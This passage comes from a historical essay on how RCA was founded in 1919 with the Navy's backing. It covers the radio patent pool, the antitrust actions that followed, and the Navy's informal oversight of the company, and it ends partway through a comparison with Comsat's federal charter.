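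RCA had no laboratory of its own in 1919 and depended on General Electric's. It is hard to say how much of that research the settlement helped to preserve. General Electric and AT&T had both worked on vacuum tubes for years before RCA existed. But Aitken notes that General Electric could have left radio in 1919 with no perceptible effect on its earnings. RCA gave it an outlet for radio equipment, and so a reason to stay. Aitken still doubts that General Electric would have left without RCA, because the company was used to building new businesses on its inventions.

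### What the Navy kept

The Navy handled its own military communications rather than entrusting them to RCA. Its high-power stations, which used arc transmitters from the Federal Telegraph Company, linked all its major bases and gave it reliable contact with the fleet. According to Aitken, no other navy could do this until years later. The Navy also kept a former German station at Sayville, New York, when it returned the others. It had already bought most of American Marconi's coastal stations, so RCA did not inherit them.

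The United States therefore avoided state operation only in commercial long-distance radio. If RCA's service had failed in a crisis, the government could still have reached its ships and bases. That made it much less risky to leave commercial traffic to a private company.

The Navy sponsored RCA but gained less technology from it than one might expect. RCA wanted to use more than 140 government-owned patents, including some confiscated from German owners. The Navy was willing to license them to any American company that licensed its own patents in return. According to Howeth, RCA refused. A rival, the International Radio Telegraph Company, accepted these terms in August 1920. This gave the government the right to use the heterodyne receiver, which made continuous-wave signals audible.

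### Would another course have worked?

State ownership would have removed foreign control most completely, and the Navy had shown that it could run a transatlantic service. A state operator could also have made agreements abroad. Norway's government telegraph service, for instance, ran the other end of RCA's Norwegian circuit. But a House committee had already shelved the idea of state ownership, and in July 1919 President Wilson approved a law that returned the telephone, telegraph and cable systems to their owners.

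General Electric still used government ownership as a threat. When Isaacs was slow to help collect stockholders' votes for the merger that autumn, Davis cabled a lawyer in London that only the RCA plan had held back Daniels's campaign for government ownership. He asked the lawyer to make Isaacs understand that his cooperation was essential.

Blocking the alternator sale and doing nothing else would probably have failed. Patents no longer restricted the basic arc transmitter, and the engineer Cyril Elwell was building inexpensive arc stations for customers such as the British Admiralty and the Italian government. Suitable tubes were only a few years away. A block would have delayed the Marconi companies but left American Marconi under its British parent.

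An American buyout of the British shares came much closer to the Navy's aim. Around the start of the war, Hooper had told Nally that American Marconi should free itself from British control. In April 1919 Nally wrote in his diary that the only apparent solution was for the new American company to buy out the British interests. General Electric bought them out a few months later. The purchase changed who controlled the stations, and RCA's exclusive right to sell General Electric's radio equipment added nothing to that change.

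Isaacs might not have sold for cash alone, because he also wanted alternators, patent rights for the empire and protection for his existing markets. General Electric could offer the alternators and patent rights, while a group of American investors could have offered little except a higher price.

A law against foreign-controlled stations would have weakened his position. British Marconi would have had to sell its stake, whoever the buyer was, or see American Marconi lose its stations. Fear of such a law had already helped persuade its directors to sell in 1919. A law would also have applied to every company that entered the business later, whereas RCA's articles of incorporation bound only RCA.

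That gap worried the people who had arranged the settlement. In December 1921 Young complained to the navy secretary that Congress had still not stopped foreign interests from building radio stations in the United States. He warned that foreign governments could use such stations to dictate the terms of American communications. In his reply, which Howeth prints in part, the secretary called it essential to deny foreigners station licenses.

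A law of this kind, together with an American purchase of American Marconi, would probably have met the Navy's aim more durably than RCA did. The British directors' fear is good evidence that it would have worked, but there is much less reason to think Congress would have passed it in time. Congress had not done so by the end of 1921, although the Navy had earlier asked for state ownership, a far larger step.

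RCA's great advantage was speed. British Marconi agreed to sell five months after the Navy intervened, and it had sold its stake before the government returned the stations. The settlement made good sense as a stopgap, but two years later Young and the Navy were still waiting for the law.

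## What did the settlement cost in competition?

The settlement left the United States with almost no competition in overseas commercial radio. RCA and its partners then tried to control the sale of home receivers too, using patents they had pooled so that somebody could lawfully build a complete set. They lost most of that market in the 1920s because demand grew too fast for them to meet it or to stop their rivals with lawsuits. The attempt still hurt competitors, who faced legal costs, could not buy certain parts and later had to pay royalties. Navy officers did much to cause the overseas monopoly. The fight over receivers would probably have happened without them, though on more even terms.

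### A stalemate over patents

Even with American Marconi's stations, RCA lacked patents it needed, as did every other radio company. A 1919 Navy investigation, cited in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, found that none of the Navy's suppliers could lawfully build a complete transmitter or receiver. During the war, the government had taken on the liability for infringement and manufacturers had used one another's inventions freely, but that protection ended with the war.

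The vacuum tube was the hardest case because the modern version needed inventions that belonged to different companies. The tube could detect, amplify and generate radio signals. American Marconi, and then RCA, owned John Ambrose Fleming's patent on a tube with two working elements. AT&T owned Lee de Forest's patent on the three-element tube, which could amplify. Neither owner could sell a three-element tube without the other's permission. General Electric and AT&T also both claimed the high vacuum that made the tube dependable, and Maclaurin counts twenty important disputes between them over who had invented what.

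Some of these claims were weak. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the high vacuum was not a patentable invention (Reich 1977, *Research, Patents, and the Struggle to Control Radio*). Reich argues that companies did much of their research in these years to gain bargaining power over one another, and he calls such work "non-productive." But nobody in 1919 could know how the courts would rule, and the deadlock between Fleming's patent and de Forest's did not depend on whether the high vacuum was patentable.

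### How the pool divided the business

General Electric and RCA had exchanged patent rights when RCA was founded. In January 1920 the Navy's engineering bureau wrote to General Electric and AT&T, asking them to settle their differences so that the public could buy tubes. The two companies signed a cross-license on 1 July and extended it to RCA. It covered existing and future patents for ten years, without royalties. AT&T also bought $2.5 million of RCA stock. United Fruit, which owned radio patents through a manufacturing subsidiary, joined in March 1921.

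Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, first tried to compete. In 1920 it bought into the International Radio Telegraph Company, which owned important patents on reception, and paid $335,000 for receiver circuits by the inventor Edwin Armstrong. The company's president then sailed to Europe to find partners who would exchange messages with its stations, but RCA had already signed up the main ones. A transatlantic station is of little use without a partner on the other side, so Westinghouse traded its patents for a place in the group on 30 June 1921.

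| Company | Main patents it contributed | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric | The alternator, improved tubes | With Westinghouse, the exclusive right to make receiving sets; 60 percent of RCA's orders |
| Westinghouse | Armstrong's circuits, heterodyne reception | With General Electric, the exclusive right to make receiving sets; 40 percent of RCA's orders |
| AT&T | De Forest's three-element tube | Exclusive rights in wire telephony and telegraphy, in radio linked to its telephone network, and in broadcast transmitters |
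| RCA | Fleming's two-element tube | The exclusive right to sell the sets that General Electric and Westinghouse made |
| United Fruit | Crystal detectors, through its subsidiary | Limited cross-licenses |

The exchange of patents ended the stalemate, but the exclusive rights went further than was needed to end it. For instance, RCA had to split its orders 60/40 between General Electric and Westinghouse, so neither company could win a larger share by building a better or cheaper set. That rule protected the two companies from competition with each other but did nothing to clear patents.

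The partners had also divided the industry before broadcasting took off. Their 1920 contract gave General Electric the rights to radio telephones "for amateur purposes," which seemed a minor concession until amateurs became a mass market. AT&T decided that its own rights covered every broadcasting station. From 1923 it demanded license fees of $500 to $3,000 from stations and barred them from selling airtime, though it sold airtime on its own New York station, WEAF. It also refused to connect its telephone lines to competing stations.

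RCA objected, and an arbitrator largely took its side. AT&T, itself a member of the pool, then obtained a legal opinion that the pool's contract, as the arbitrator read it, would violate the antitrust laws. The dispute ended in 1926, when AT&T sold WEAF to RCA for $1 million and left broadcasting.

### The vacuum tube as a lever

RCA controlled the manufacture, sale and use of all radio tubes until Fleming's patent expired in November 1922, according to the FCC. It used this control to win business in markets where it faced competitors.

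In ship radio, RCA refused to sell tubes to rival operators, or to shipowners who did not take its equipment or its maintenance service. The Navy protested, and in April 1922 RCA's directors agreed to supply rivals, a change that RCA's house magazine attributed to "the call of humanitarianism." The agreement covered only messages to and from ships and aircraft. Competing shore stations could lease only low-powered transmitters, for a royalty tied to their gross business.

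The Independent Wireless Telegraph Company rejected these terms and bought tubes from de Forest once Fleming's patent had expired. RCA sued in April 1923 and named de Forest as a fellow plaintiff because his old patent was at issue. He declined to appear, and the court would not consider the case without him. RCA was still supplying 759 ships at the end of 1923, 54 more than at the start, according to its *Annual Report of the Directors* (1924).

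RCA also used the tube against makers of home receivers. Many of them sold sets with empty sockets, and customers bought the tubes separately. RCA sued some of them, arguing that the sockets themselves showed an intent to infringe. It also required dealers to return a burnt-out tube for each new one they bought, and attached warnings against using its tubes in other companies' equipment. These measures made it harder for customers to buy a rival's set and fill it with RCA tubes.

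De Forest had kept the right to sell tubes to amateurs. When RCA tried to restrict his company's sales, a judge found that RCA was using an old clause, written to protect AT&T's paid message service, "to reduce competition in the 'amateur' field." De Forest's company still went bankrupt in 1926.

Tube prices suggest what the monopoly cost buyers. In trade figures that Maclaurin reprints, the average tube sold for $6.00 in 1922 and $2.67 in 1923, the first full year after Fleming's patent expired. Output also rose from 1 million tubes to 4.5 million, which would have lowered costs under any owner, so the expiry probably explains only part of the drop. But larger factories alone are unlikely to have cut the price by more than half in one year.

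### Why RCA lost most set sales

RCA was the exclusive agent for the country's largest electrical manufacturers, and Douglas writes in *Radio Manufacturers of the 1920's* (1991) that the company should have led in receivers too. Its sales did grow quickly.

| Year | RCA's gross sales | All home radio apparatus | RCA as a share | Complete sets sold in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | $1.5 million | No figure | No figure | No figure |
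| 1922 | $11.3 million | $60 million | 19% | 100,000 |
| 1923 | $22.5 million | $136 million | 17% | 550,000 |
| 1924 | About $50 million | $358 million | 14% | 1,500,000 |

The usual figure for RCA's share of set sales, about 19 percent, probably comes from the 1922 data. If so, it isn't a share of set sales, because the industry total of $60 million also includes aerials, batteries and other equipment. Many listeners then built their own receivers, and complete sets accounted for only $5 million of the total and tubes for $6 million. RCA's sales were larger than those two categories combined, so either it sold a good deal of other equipment or the trade figures are rough. RCA also sold through distributors, so if the industry totals are retail values, its true share was higher in every year. Maclaurin's figure is safer, and it puts RCA's share at less than half of the sets sold in the country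 in 1927.

That was still a poor result for a group that held about 2,000 patents. Patent owners had to sue to enforce their rights, and lawsuits took years. By 1924 about 300 companies were making sets, many without patent rights, and RCA could not sue them all. Some makers did not need RCA's permission. The Garod Company sold a $5 pocket-sized receiver that used a crystal instead of a tube, and there were too many suitable crystals for anyone to control them all.

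Seventeen other companies held licenses that Armstrong had granted before Westinghouse bought his patents. The licenses covered sales to amateurs and carried a 5 percent royalty. One licensee, Tri-City Electric of Davenport, Iowa, had started in a partner's cellar and was soon supplying the mail-order company Montgomery Ward. When Westinghouse sued, the courts stopped Tri-City from hiring another factory to build its sets but upheld its right to sell through distributors.

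According to the minutes of RCA's patent committee for 3 August 1922, these licensees offered to pay a 15 percent royalty, three times the existing rate, if RCA did not limit how much they could sell. David Sarnoff, RCA's commercial manager, reported that only the limit on volume stood in the way of a deal. The committee recommended ending the talks and suing. It wanted enough suits in progress that no time would be lost "if one defendant goes out of business." RCA was turning down a high price for the use of its patents, which is the clearest evidence that it meant to restrict its rivals' output.

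A new circuit then let independent companies avoid Armstrong's. Alan Hazeltine, an engineering professor who had designed receivers for the Navy, invented the neutrodyne, which stopped tube sets from squealing and disturbing the neighbors' reception. A group of manufacturers, eventually fourteen, began selling neutrodyne sets in 1923. RCA sued over two older patents from its partners' laboratories. It lost at trial and won on appeal in 1927, but the independents had sold an estimated $50 million worth of neutrodynes before the case was tried.

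RCA's structure kept General Electric and Westinghouse from competing with each other, but it also slowed RCA down and made both manufacturers worse at competing with other companies. RCA's sales department had to agree on each design with the two manufacturers and place orders months ahead, so it was often left with outdated sets while small companies brought out new models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

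Complaints about tubes and lawsuits reached Congress. In February 1923 a House committee report, *Radio patents* (White, 1923), supported a resolution asking the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to find out who owned the patents and how the owners used them. The commission's report, dated 1 December 1923, covered the control of patents, agreements with foreign companies, and the manufacture and sale of equipment (Federal Trade Commission, 1924).

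The commission found that RCA had acquired every high-power station in the country except the government's and had practically no competition in radio communication. Because of RCA's agreements abroad, hardly any foreign radio message could reach the United States except through the company. On receivers, the commission described the tube monopoly that had lasted until 1922. It warned that if RCA won its pending suits against Armstrong's seventeen licensees, the decision would "prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets."

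The commission's findings on ship radio were less damning: it called RCA dominant but listed six competitors. Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported that the commission left the House to judge whether anyone had broken the antitrust laws.

Early in 1924 the commission made the accusation itself, in a complaint against RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Western Electric, Westinghouse, the International Radio Telegraph Company, United Fruit and its former subsidiary, Wireless Specialty Apparatus. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reported that the commission charged them with forming a monopoly in radio apparatus that would last beyond the life of their existing patents. This was the strongest legal point against the pool. A patent is a lawful monopoly that ends after a fixed term, but the partners had also promised each other their future inventions, and some of their agreements ran until 1945. The same companies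 would therefore hold new patents as the old ones expired.

RCA told its stockholders that the 1923 report was in many respects "highly complimentary" and that a full investigation would find its position sound. The commission eventually dismissed the complaint, but the case seems to have influenced RCA while it was pending. Maclaurin suggests that RCA avoided imposing sales quotas on other manufacturers in 1927 partly because it doubted the quotas would survive in court while the government was attacking its agreements.

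The Justice Department sued in 1930, and the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order agreed by both sides, in November 1932. General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their RCA stock, and RCA, which had gained the right to make receivers in 1930, began making transmitters too. This separated three companies that should have been competing, but it came eleven years after Westinghouse joined the group and almost nine after the commission's report. Many of the small manufacturers that RCA had sued in the early 1920s had closed by then. The decree also let RCA keep its patents and royalties. At the same time, RCA's broadcasting subsidiary, NBC, signed contracts to run the programming of five stations owned by General Electric and Westinghouse.

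### Could open licensing have done the same?

In RCA's defense, somebody had to combine the patents before anyone could lawfully sell a modern receiver, and the companies deserve credit for doing it. Armstrong himself testified that a manufacturer needed practically all the known inventions to build workable equipment. Without an agreement, General Electric and AT&T might have blocked each other's tubes until the patents expired or the courts invalidated them.

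But the partners could combine their patents and still let other companies make radio sets. In 1927, after winning the neutrodyne case, RCA began to license other manufacturers for 7.5 percent of the selling price. At first it accepted only large companies and withheld its best circuit, the superheterodyne. According to one story, a Missouri senator sat in Sarnoff's office and refused to leave until a company from his state got its license. By 1929 RCA was licensing any reputable manufacturer, and rough estimates put its royalties at $6 million to $7 million a year.

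Customers soon benefited from the licensees. Emerson brought out small, cheap table sets, and Philco, which had made batteries, matched RCA's sales volume by 1940. But the manufacturers resented paying a competitor and fought over the royalty rate, which RCA cut to 5 percent in 1932 and 2.25 percent in 1939. The early restrictions may also have kept some companies out. By one count that Maclaurin prints, 161 firms started making sets in 1926 and only 26 in 1927. But the industry was already shrinking, since 261 firms left in 1926, before RCA won its case.

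Open licensing seems a fair thing to expect of the partners in 1921, even though RCA managed it only in 1927. AT&T would hardly have handed over de Forest's patent without protection for its telephone business, but that protection did not depend on who made home receivers. The partners could also have earned a good return from open licensing almost from the start, since the Armstrong licensees offered 15 percent in 1922, double the rate RCA accepted five years later.

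A better argument for exclusive rights is that they paid for research. General Electric's laboratory produced a much better loudspeaker in 1925, while most of the independents did little research and competed on price, styling and advertising. But royalties could have supported the same laboratories, and after 1927 they did bring the patent owners a large income. Howeth, who generally approves of the Navy's part in founding RCA, concludes that licensing reputable manufacturers early would have served the public, and that RCA's refusal cost stockholders and the public millions. The evidence supports him. Even a 1926 article in Radio Broadcast that defended RCA against the charge of wanting a monopoly in sets credited the public's enthusiasm for radio to the hundreds of designs that listeners could buy or build.

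### What the state's brokering added

Patents alone would have caused much of the trouble over receivers. General Electric had already restricted competition in electric lamps without the Navy's help. It controlled the main lamp patents and licensed other manufacturers only up to a fixed percentage of its own sales, a practice the Supreme Court upheld in 1926. General Electric and AT&T also had strong reasons of their own to trade radio patents, and they would probably then have divided the field and sued small companies anyway. The Navy did not ask for the 60/40 split or the restrictions on tubes.

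The Navy did help bring the patents together under one group. If it had let American Marconi remain independent, under British or American owners, Fleming's patent would have stayed with a company outside General Electric's control. American Marconi had also been by far the most important radio manufacturer before the war. After the merger, General Electric bought American Marconi's New Jersey factory, and RCA agreed not to manufacture. Had American Marconi stayed independent, AT&T and General Electric would still have needed a license from it, and the three might have formed a pool. But one more large company would have been able to make radio sets, and it would have had less reason to accept General Electric's terms.

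The state's responsibility is greater in overseas radio, where Navy officers had wanted a monopoly from the start. RCA's early agreements with foreign operators then shut out Westinghouse, the only American rival with the money and patents to challenge it across the Atlantic. Customers lost the chance of competition between radio companies, but they gained some competition between radio and cable. RCA claimed that its lower rates had forced the cable companies to cut theirs to Britain and France in 1923, which is plausible, since the cable companies matched the rates RCA was already charging.

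The officers had at least considered a remedy for the patents. Howeth writes that the federal charter they planned in 1919 would have made RCA a patent-holding agency that freely licensed reputable manufacturers. It is doubtful how binding this would have been, because the accompanying contract offered General Electric so much protection. RCA had no such charter, however, so it had no duty to license anyone.

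## What did informal government oversight achieve, and who was accountable?

Without a charter, the Navy influenced RCA mainly through an officer at its board meetings and through Hooper's letters to Young. These gave the Navy plenty of information and a hearing on most large decisions, but when they disagreed, RCA usually did what it wanted. No law set out what the company owed the public or made any department responsible for checking.

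### The officer at the board meetings

On 3 January 1920 Edward Nally, RCA's president, asked President Wilson to name a naval officer of captain's rank or above to attend directors' and stockholders' meetings and present the government's views on radio communication. The Navy Department proposed Bullard, and Wilson approved him on 14 January. Howeth mentions no vote or veto for him. RCA's articles left government participation to the directors, so they could presumably have withdrawn the invitation.

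Bullard took the job seriously. Howeth writes that he attended 29 of the 32 meetings between January 1920 and 28 July 1931. The year must be a mistake, probably for 1921, because Howeth's apparent source is an article from 1923 and he notes that Bullard was dead by 1929. Aitken writes that Bullard attended almost every meeting until the Navy posted him to the Far East in July 1921. Thirty-two meetings by then would mean one about every two and a half weeks, which is plausible for a new company negotiating several large deals.

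According to Aitken, RCA cleared most of its major decisions informally with the Navy in this period. But Bullard was not a neutral observer. He had asked General Electric to protect American radio less than a year before he began monitoring RCA, and he later wrote that he was proud to have helped develop "such strong control of radio activities." Neither he nor Hooper gained financially, and both turned down posts at RCA.

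The purchase of Westinghouse's radio company showed that the seat guaranteed little. Young had asked Hooper whether he would rather see Westinghouse compete with RCA abroad or join it. Hooper preferred a merger because he thought there was too little international traffic for two companies. His conditions were real competition for government equipment orders and official consultation with the government before any final decision. Young signed a preliminary agreement with Westinghouse in March 1921 and the final contracts followed on 30 June, but the official consultation never took place.

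Bullard was still attending board meetings. Yet in September Hooper dismissed newspaper reports of the deal as incorrect, citing Young's "repeated assurances." Either Bullard did not hear about the purchase at the meetings, or Hooper never learned of it. Young later apologized, saying that the others had signed while he was in Japan. That could explain the final contracts, but Young had signed the March agreement himself. In November Hooper wrote in an official memorandum that "we must take his word for nothing."

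### Vacuum tubes for ships

Hooper wrote the January 1920 letter that asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their tube patents, though his chief signed it. He wanted ships to be able to buy tubes for their receivers. As he later told Congress, he also wanted the Navy to be able to buy equipment without taking on patent liability.

The companies went much further and divided up the radio business. Aitken thinks they would almost certainly have made an agreement without the Navy's letter, since General Electric's patent chief had drafted notes for the negotiations before it arrived. But the letter gave both companies a public-spirited reason for an arrangement that might violate the antitrust laws, and AT&T quoted it at length when announcing the deal.

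RCA's refusal to supply tubes to its rivals in ship radio angered Hooper. On 11 December 1920 he complained to Young that several people at RCA were determined to monopolize radio apparatus. Young replied a month later that Hooper expected too much too soon, and asked for patience while he taught RCA's staff to cooperate with the government.

In his answer of 17 January, Hooper demanded that RCA sell tubes without restriction, arguing that tube sales and goodwill would make up for any ship business it lost. He wanted two strong companies in ship-to-shore service, with shipowners free to choose between them. He also objected to RCA's plan for a complete chain of coastal stations, which he blamed on Sarnoff and others who had returned to old Marconi habits. If RCA persisted, he warned, the Navy would inevitably withdraw from "any agreements now observed by the Government." Howeth found no reply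 to these points in Hooper's papers.

The threat was probably weak. The Navy had never signed the 1919 contract, which would have given General Electric the most protection. It also could not easily take its orders elsewhere, because Western Electric was losing interest in government radio contracts and General Electric was becoming the Navy's only supplier. The engineering bureau sent General Electric and AT&T another protest in April 1921. RCA responded by implying that it would sue commercial users who put tubes in other companies' equipment.

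On 21 April 1922, sixteen months after Hooper's first complaint, RCA's directors agreed to supply rival operators. At the same meeting they agreed to license companies that made equipment for the government, provided nobody used it for paid messages. Anyone who rejected the terms and kept infringing RCA's patents would face a lawsuit.

The Navy thus got the tubes for merchant ships that it had originally asked for, but not unrestricted sales. Hooper's pressure probably helped, though he had little to bargain with. RCA was also about to lose some of its control over tubes, because Fleming's patent would expire in less than seven months.

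### Patents the Navy could trade

The government was in a better position to bargain over patents, because it owned some that radio companies wanted. RCA still refused to license its own patents in exchange, and the Navy took no further action. RCA could refuse because it had the alternator and was gaining access to AT&T's tube patents.

Westinghouse had no modern transmitter and badly needed the arc patents that the Navy had bought from the Federal Telegraph Company. Hooper offered Westinghouse's radio subsidiary a license in exchange for $250,000 and the right to use the heterodyne receiver. The company refused to pay, and Hooper dropped the fee. He later wrote that the heterodyne "was worth a lot more than the arc patents." The two sides signed in August 1920. That autumn, the subsidiary gained the right to use Armstrong's circuits, and so did the Navy.

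Hooper also hoped to turn Westinghouse into a second supplier, because he thought General Electric had begun to dictate what equipment the Navy should have. That hope faded within a year, when Westinghouse joined RCA.

The patent exchange was the Navy's clearest success, and it owed almost nothing to the informal relationship with RCA. The Navy owned something a rival needed and put the bargain in a signed contract.

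### The dispute over China

In January 1921 the Federal Telegraph Company agreed with the Chinese government to build one station for traffic across the Pacific and four for traffic within China. The British, Japanese and Danish governments objected that their own companies already had concessions in China. The State Department supported Federal. Because the Chinese contract required Federal to own the patents on its equipment, the Navy returned the arc patents to the company and kept a license.

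Young wanted RCA to have no American competitor in international radio. He proposed that the companies pool their Chinese concessions, much as RCA and its European partners had done in South America, with RCA and Federal together forming the American part. On 12 December he took the matter to Senator Elihu Root, a US delegate to the disarmament conference then meeting in Washington. Young suggested that if the pool was undesirable, the government should let Federal build the stations in China but give RCA the American end of the circuit. Edwin Denby, who had succeeded Daniels as navy secretary, approved the general plan on the condition that the foreign governments agree and that no company gain a monopoly of transpacific radio in the United States.

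Root asked the Navy for a briefing, which Hooper and another officer gave on 21 December. According to Hooper's memorandum, he told Root that "monopoly is a very bad thing." He argued that it held back the development of radio and hurt both equipment buyers and service to ships. RCA already had a strong monopoly everywhere except the Far East. Now that Westinghouse had joined it, Federal was the only possible competitor left in long-distance radio.

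Hooper had offered General Electric the Navy's help in getting a monopoly of long-distance radio less than three years earlier, but his views had not changed as much as this suggests. In December 1920 he had written that for the moment only a monopoly could operate radio efficiently, but that a combination in manufacturing and sales would harm the public. A month before he briefed Root, he still thought a monopoly of international traffic might be desirable, but he wanted written commitments from RCA and General Electric before the government handed them that monopoly "on a silver platter."

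With Root, he also gave up on the international monopoly, at least in the Pacific. He wanted Federal to serve the Far East and the west coasts of North and South America, and RCA to serve everywhere else. The two would then compete mainly in making and selling equipment. The Westinghouse deal probably did most to change his mind, because it removed the competitor he had been helping and destroyed his trust in Young.

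At first the Navy seemed to have won. Root saw that a monopoly was trying to enlist him, and he passed the papers to the secretary of state. In January he turned down Young's request to put China on the conference agenda. The Navy had more leverage here than over tubes because it had the support of the State Department and of a rival company that already held a concession.

But Federal lacked the money and factories to build the stations, and American investors seemed unlikely to buy enough of the Chinese bonds meant to pay for them. In September 1922 RCA and Federal formed a joint company to carry out the contract, and RCA received 70 percent of the stock. The American end of the circuit would be an RCA station, as Young had wanted. The State Department then reluctantly let the joint company enter a consortium with British, French and Japanese interests. RCA had won nearly every point but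 gained little, because Japanese opposition and obstruction by Chinese officials held up the stations. In 1927 RCA settled for a station in the Philippines that relayed messages to Hong Kong.

### Who spoke for the government?

Young wrote to Denby the day after the Root briefing, arguing that competition between American stations would help foreigners at the country's expense. He also complained that several departments were trying to deal with radio, so cooperating with one often meant antagonizing another. "There is no department of the Government authorized to formulate or exercise a policy," he wrote.

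The Navy replied that President Theodore Roosevelt had put it in charge of radio policy in 1904, and that if RCA took advice elsewhere, it would have to accept the consequences. Howeth attributes this letter to Secretary Denby, while Aitken attributes it to Hooper. Denby may have sent what Hooper wrote. In Aitken's view, the Navy had little radio policy beyond Hooper's own convictions after Daniels left.

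Young was right about the law. Congress had never authorized the Navy to supervise a private radio company, although Roosevelt had acted on the report of an interdepartmental board and a 1912 law protected the Navy's radio channels. The confusion also suited RCA, which could deal with whichever department was friendliest. Young was a friend of Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, and Hooper noticed that RCA increasingly went to Hoover for guidance. When the Navy objected to the South American trusteeship, the State and Commerce departments sided with RCA.

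It is unclear what the Navy had approved. Howeth writes that Hooper and Bullard thought the trusteeship was the best solution and that the Navy sanctioned it. Aitken, however, quotes letters in which Hooper attacked arrangements of this kind. If the Navy had published a decision, RCA and later historians would have known where it stood.

### An overseer without duties to enforce

The public heard little about these quarrels. In June 1922 Radio Broadcast printed an article by Hooper that praised Young's patriotism as "totally regardless of financial considerations." The same month, Hooper wrote privately to Young that his disillusion was enough to make "a sad old man out of a patriotic, enthusiastic lad." He added that the public would not have been against RCA if the company had taken his advice on tubes, Westinghouse and China. He may have written the article some months earlier, but he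 had been complaining about RCA since 1920.

Congress was slow to learn how RCA began. Senators did not examine Wilson's supposed 1919 request to General Electric until 1929. The Federal Trade Commission had already told the public far more than the Navy ever did by printing RCA's main contracts in full as part of its 1923 inquiry. The Commission also found that Navy representatives had seen and approved every cross-license except the one with Westinghouse. Naval officers had therefore accepted exclusive agreements that another part of the government would soon attack.

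The settlement therefore failed the accountability test. A shipowner who was unable to buy a tube could complain to the Navy, which could then write to Young, but neither the shipowner nor the Navy could point to a published duty that RCA had broken. The Navy had no power to impose a penalty. It was also poorly placed to judge RCA harshly, because its officers had wanted a monopoly and had helped RCA get one. One of them, Hooper, claimed "absolute credit" for persuading the French authorities to deal with RCA.

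Aitken argues that the lack of a charter also hurt RCA, because the company could cite only naval officers' encouragement in its defense. Young and the president of AT&T saw the danger in 1920, when they told the attorney general about their patent agreement. He said only that it looked like "a good business arrangement," which was not a binding commitment. Ten years later the Justice Department sued, arguing that the companies had suppressed competition by combining their patents at RCA's founding. During the settlement talks it conceded that the original setup was legal but still insisted on breaking up the group.

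### What informality was good for

In a 1922 article in Radio Broadcast, Hooper defended the Navy's methods, writing that the situation in April 1919 had seemed to require immediate action and some secrecy. He also thought it was not feasible for the government to run commercial circuits with foreign companies as a business, and he concluded that a private American company was the only logical answer.

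The argument from speed is convincing for the spring of 1919, when General Electric might have signed with Marconi before Congress could act. It is much weaker for later years. Hooper needed sixteen months to get a partial change in how tubes were sold. By the time he proposed written commitments from RCA, in November 1921, Westinghouse had already joined and the government had lost its best chance to set conditions.

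A better defense of informal oversight is that it was flexible. A law written in 1919 would probably have dealt with long-distance telegraphy and overlooked broadcasting, which grew rapidly soon afterwards. Hooper could take up tubes, coastal stations and China as each problem arose. In the patent exchange, he could also drop the demand for cash once he saw that the heterodyne was worth more. But RCA was just as free to consult the Navy when that was useful and ignore it otherwise. A law could also have been useful without foreseeing broadcasting if it had given a regulator general powers and required it to publish its decisions.

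Informal oversight also spared the country a state monopoly, but a law that attached conditions to private station licenses would have done the same. The Navy depended on RCA's competitors for its leverage. It got the heterodyne from Westinghouse and held off Young's plan for China with Federal's help. Once RCA had brought both companies into its group, the Navy had little left to bargain with. Hooper helped weaken his own position by advising RCA to take in Westinghouse.

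### Regulators with legal powers

After broadcasting began, the main questions in radio soon fell outside the Navy's control. Somebody had to allocate frequencies, license stations and stop them from interfering with each other. Hoover wanted these powers for the Commerce Department. Congress was wary of giving it so much authority, partly because it suspected Hoover of political ambitions. In 1927 Congress instead created the Federal Radio Commission, an independent body with five members, which it replaced with the Federal Communications Commission in 1934.

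President Coolidge chose Bullard as the commission's first chairman. Time reported that the commissioners would rule radio for a year and then have the last word in disputes. Bullard, who had presented the government's views at RCA's meetings, now led the body that licensed RCA's stations. His appointment gave him a law to enforce but did not make the overseer more independent of the company he had helped to create. The commission was not especially hard on big companies, and it later gave the best frequencies, known as clear channels, to powerful stations affiliated with the broadcasting networks.

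The 1927 act barred a company from holding radio licenses once a federal court had finally found it guilty of monopolizing radio communication, including through control of equipment. RCA nearly lost its licenses after federal courts ruled that its practices in the vacuum tube business violated antitrust law. The commissioners voted three to two to let RCA keep them, on the ground that the case concerned equipment and not communication. That was a generous reading of the act, and a single changed vote could have put RCA off the air, a far stronger threat than any Hooper had been able to make. The same clause applied when the Justice Department sued RCA in 1930. After a final conviction, RCA would probably have lost both its broadcasting and its long-distance business, so it had a powerful reason to settle in 1932.

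## How did later brokered companies and consortia turn out?

Comsat, USEC and SEMATECH each resembled RCA but changed one part of the 1919 bargain. Comsat, a satellite company, got the federal charter that RCA never had, which made it far more accountable than RCA but did little to create competition. USEC, a uranium company, had a specific national security task. It completed the task, though it considered quitting partway through and later went bankrupt. SEMATECH, a research consortium for computer chips, brought rival companies together instead of favoring one of them. It probably spared its members some duplicated research, but nobody has shown that it rescued the American chip industry.

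### Comsat and its charter

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* authorized a private, profit-making company to build a worldwide satellite system together with other countries. The president chose the company's founders, with the Senate's consent, and approved its articles of incorporation.

Congress let the telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, own up to half of Comsat's voting stock between them, while no other investor could own more than 10 percent. The carriers would be Comsat's main customers, and their undersea cables would compete with its satellites. Congress also limited foreigners to 20 percent of the shares that the carriers did not own. AT&T, ITT, Western Union and other carriers held half of the stock, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. Foreigners could therefore own at most a tenth of the company,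 half of what RCA's articles had allowed.

Comsat had fifteen directors, all US citizens. Under the original act, as printed in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the carriers elected six, the other stockholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's approval. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six carrier seats alone. Congress later tied the number of carrier seats to the carriers' share of the stock, leaving them with none if they owned less than 8 percent.

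The president's three directors could vote, unlike Admiral Bullard at RCA, but the other twelve directors could outvote them. The act did not give the three a veto or require them to report to the president.

The government's real power came from other parts of the act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to make sure that Comsat bought equipment competitively and served all authorized carriers on fair terms. After its first stock offering, Comsat needed the commission's permission to issue more shares or borrow money. If the secretary of state advised that service to a particular country was in the national interest, the commission had to begin proceedings to require it. Comsat also had to tell the State Department about its foreign negotiations and report to Congress every year. The attorney general could ask a federal court to stop Comsat from violating the act or working against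 its stated purposes.

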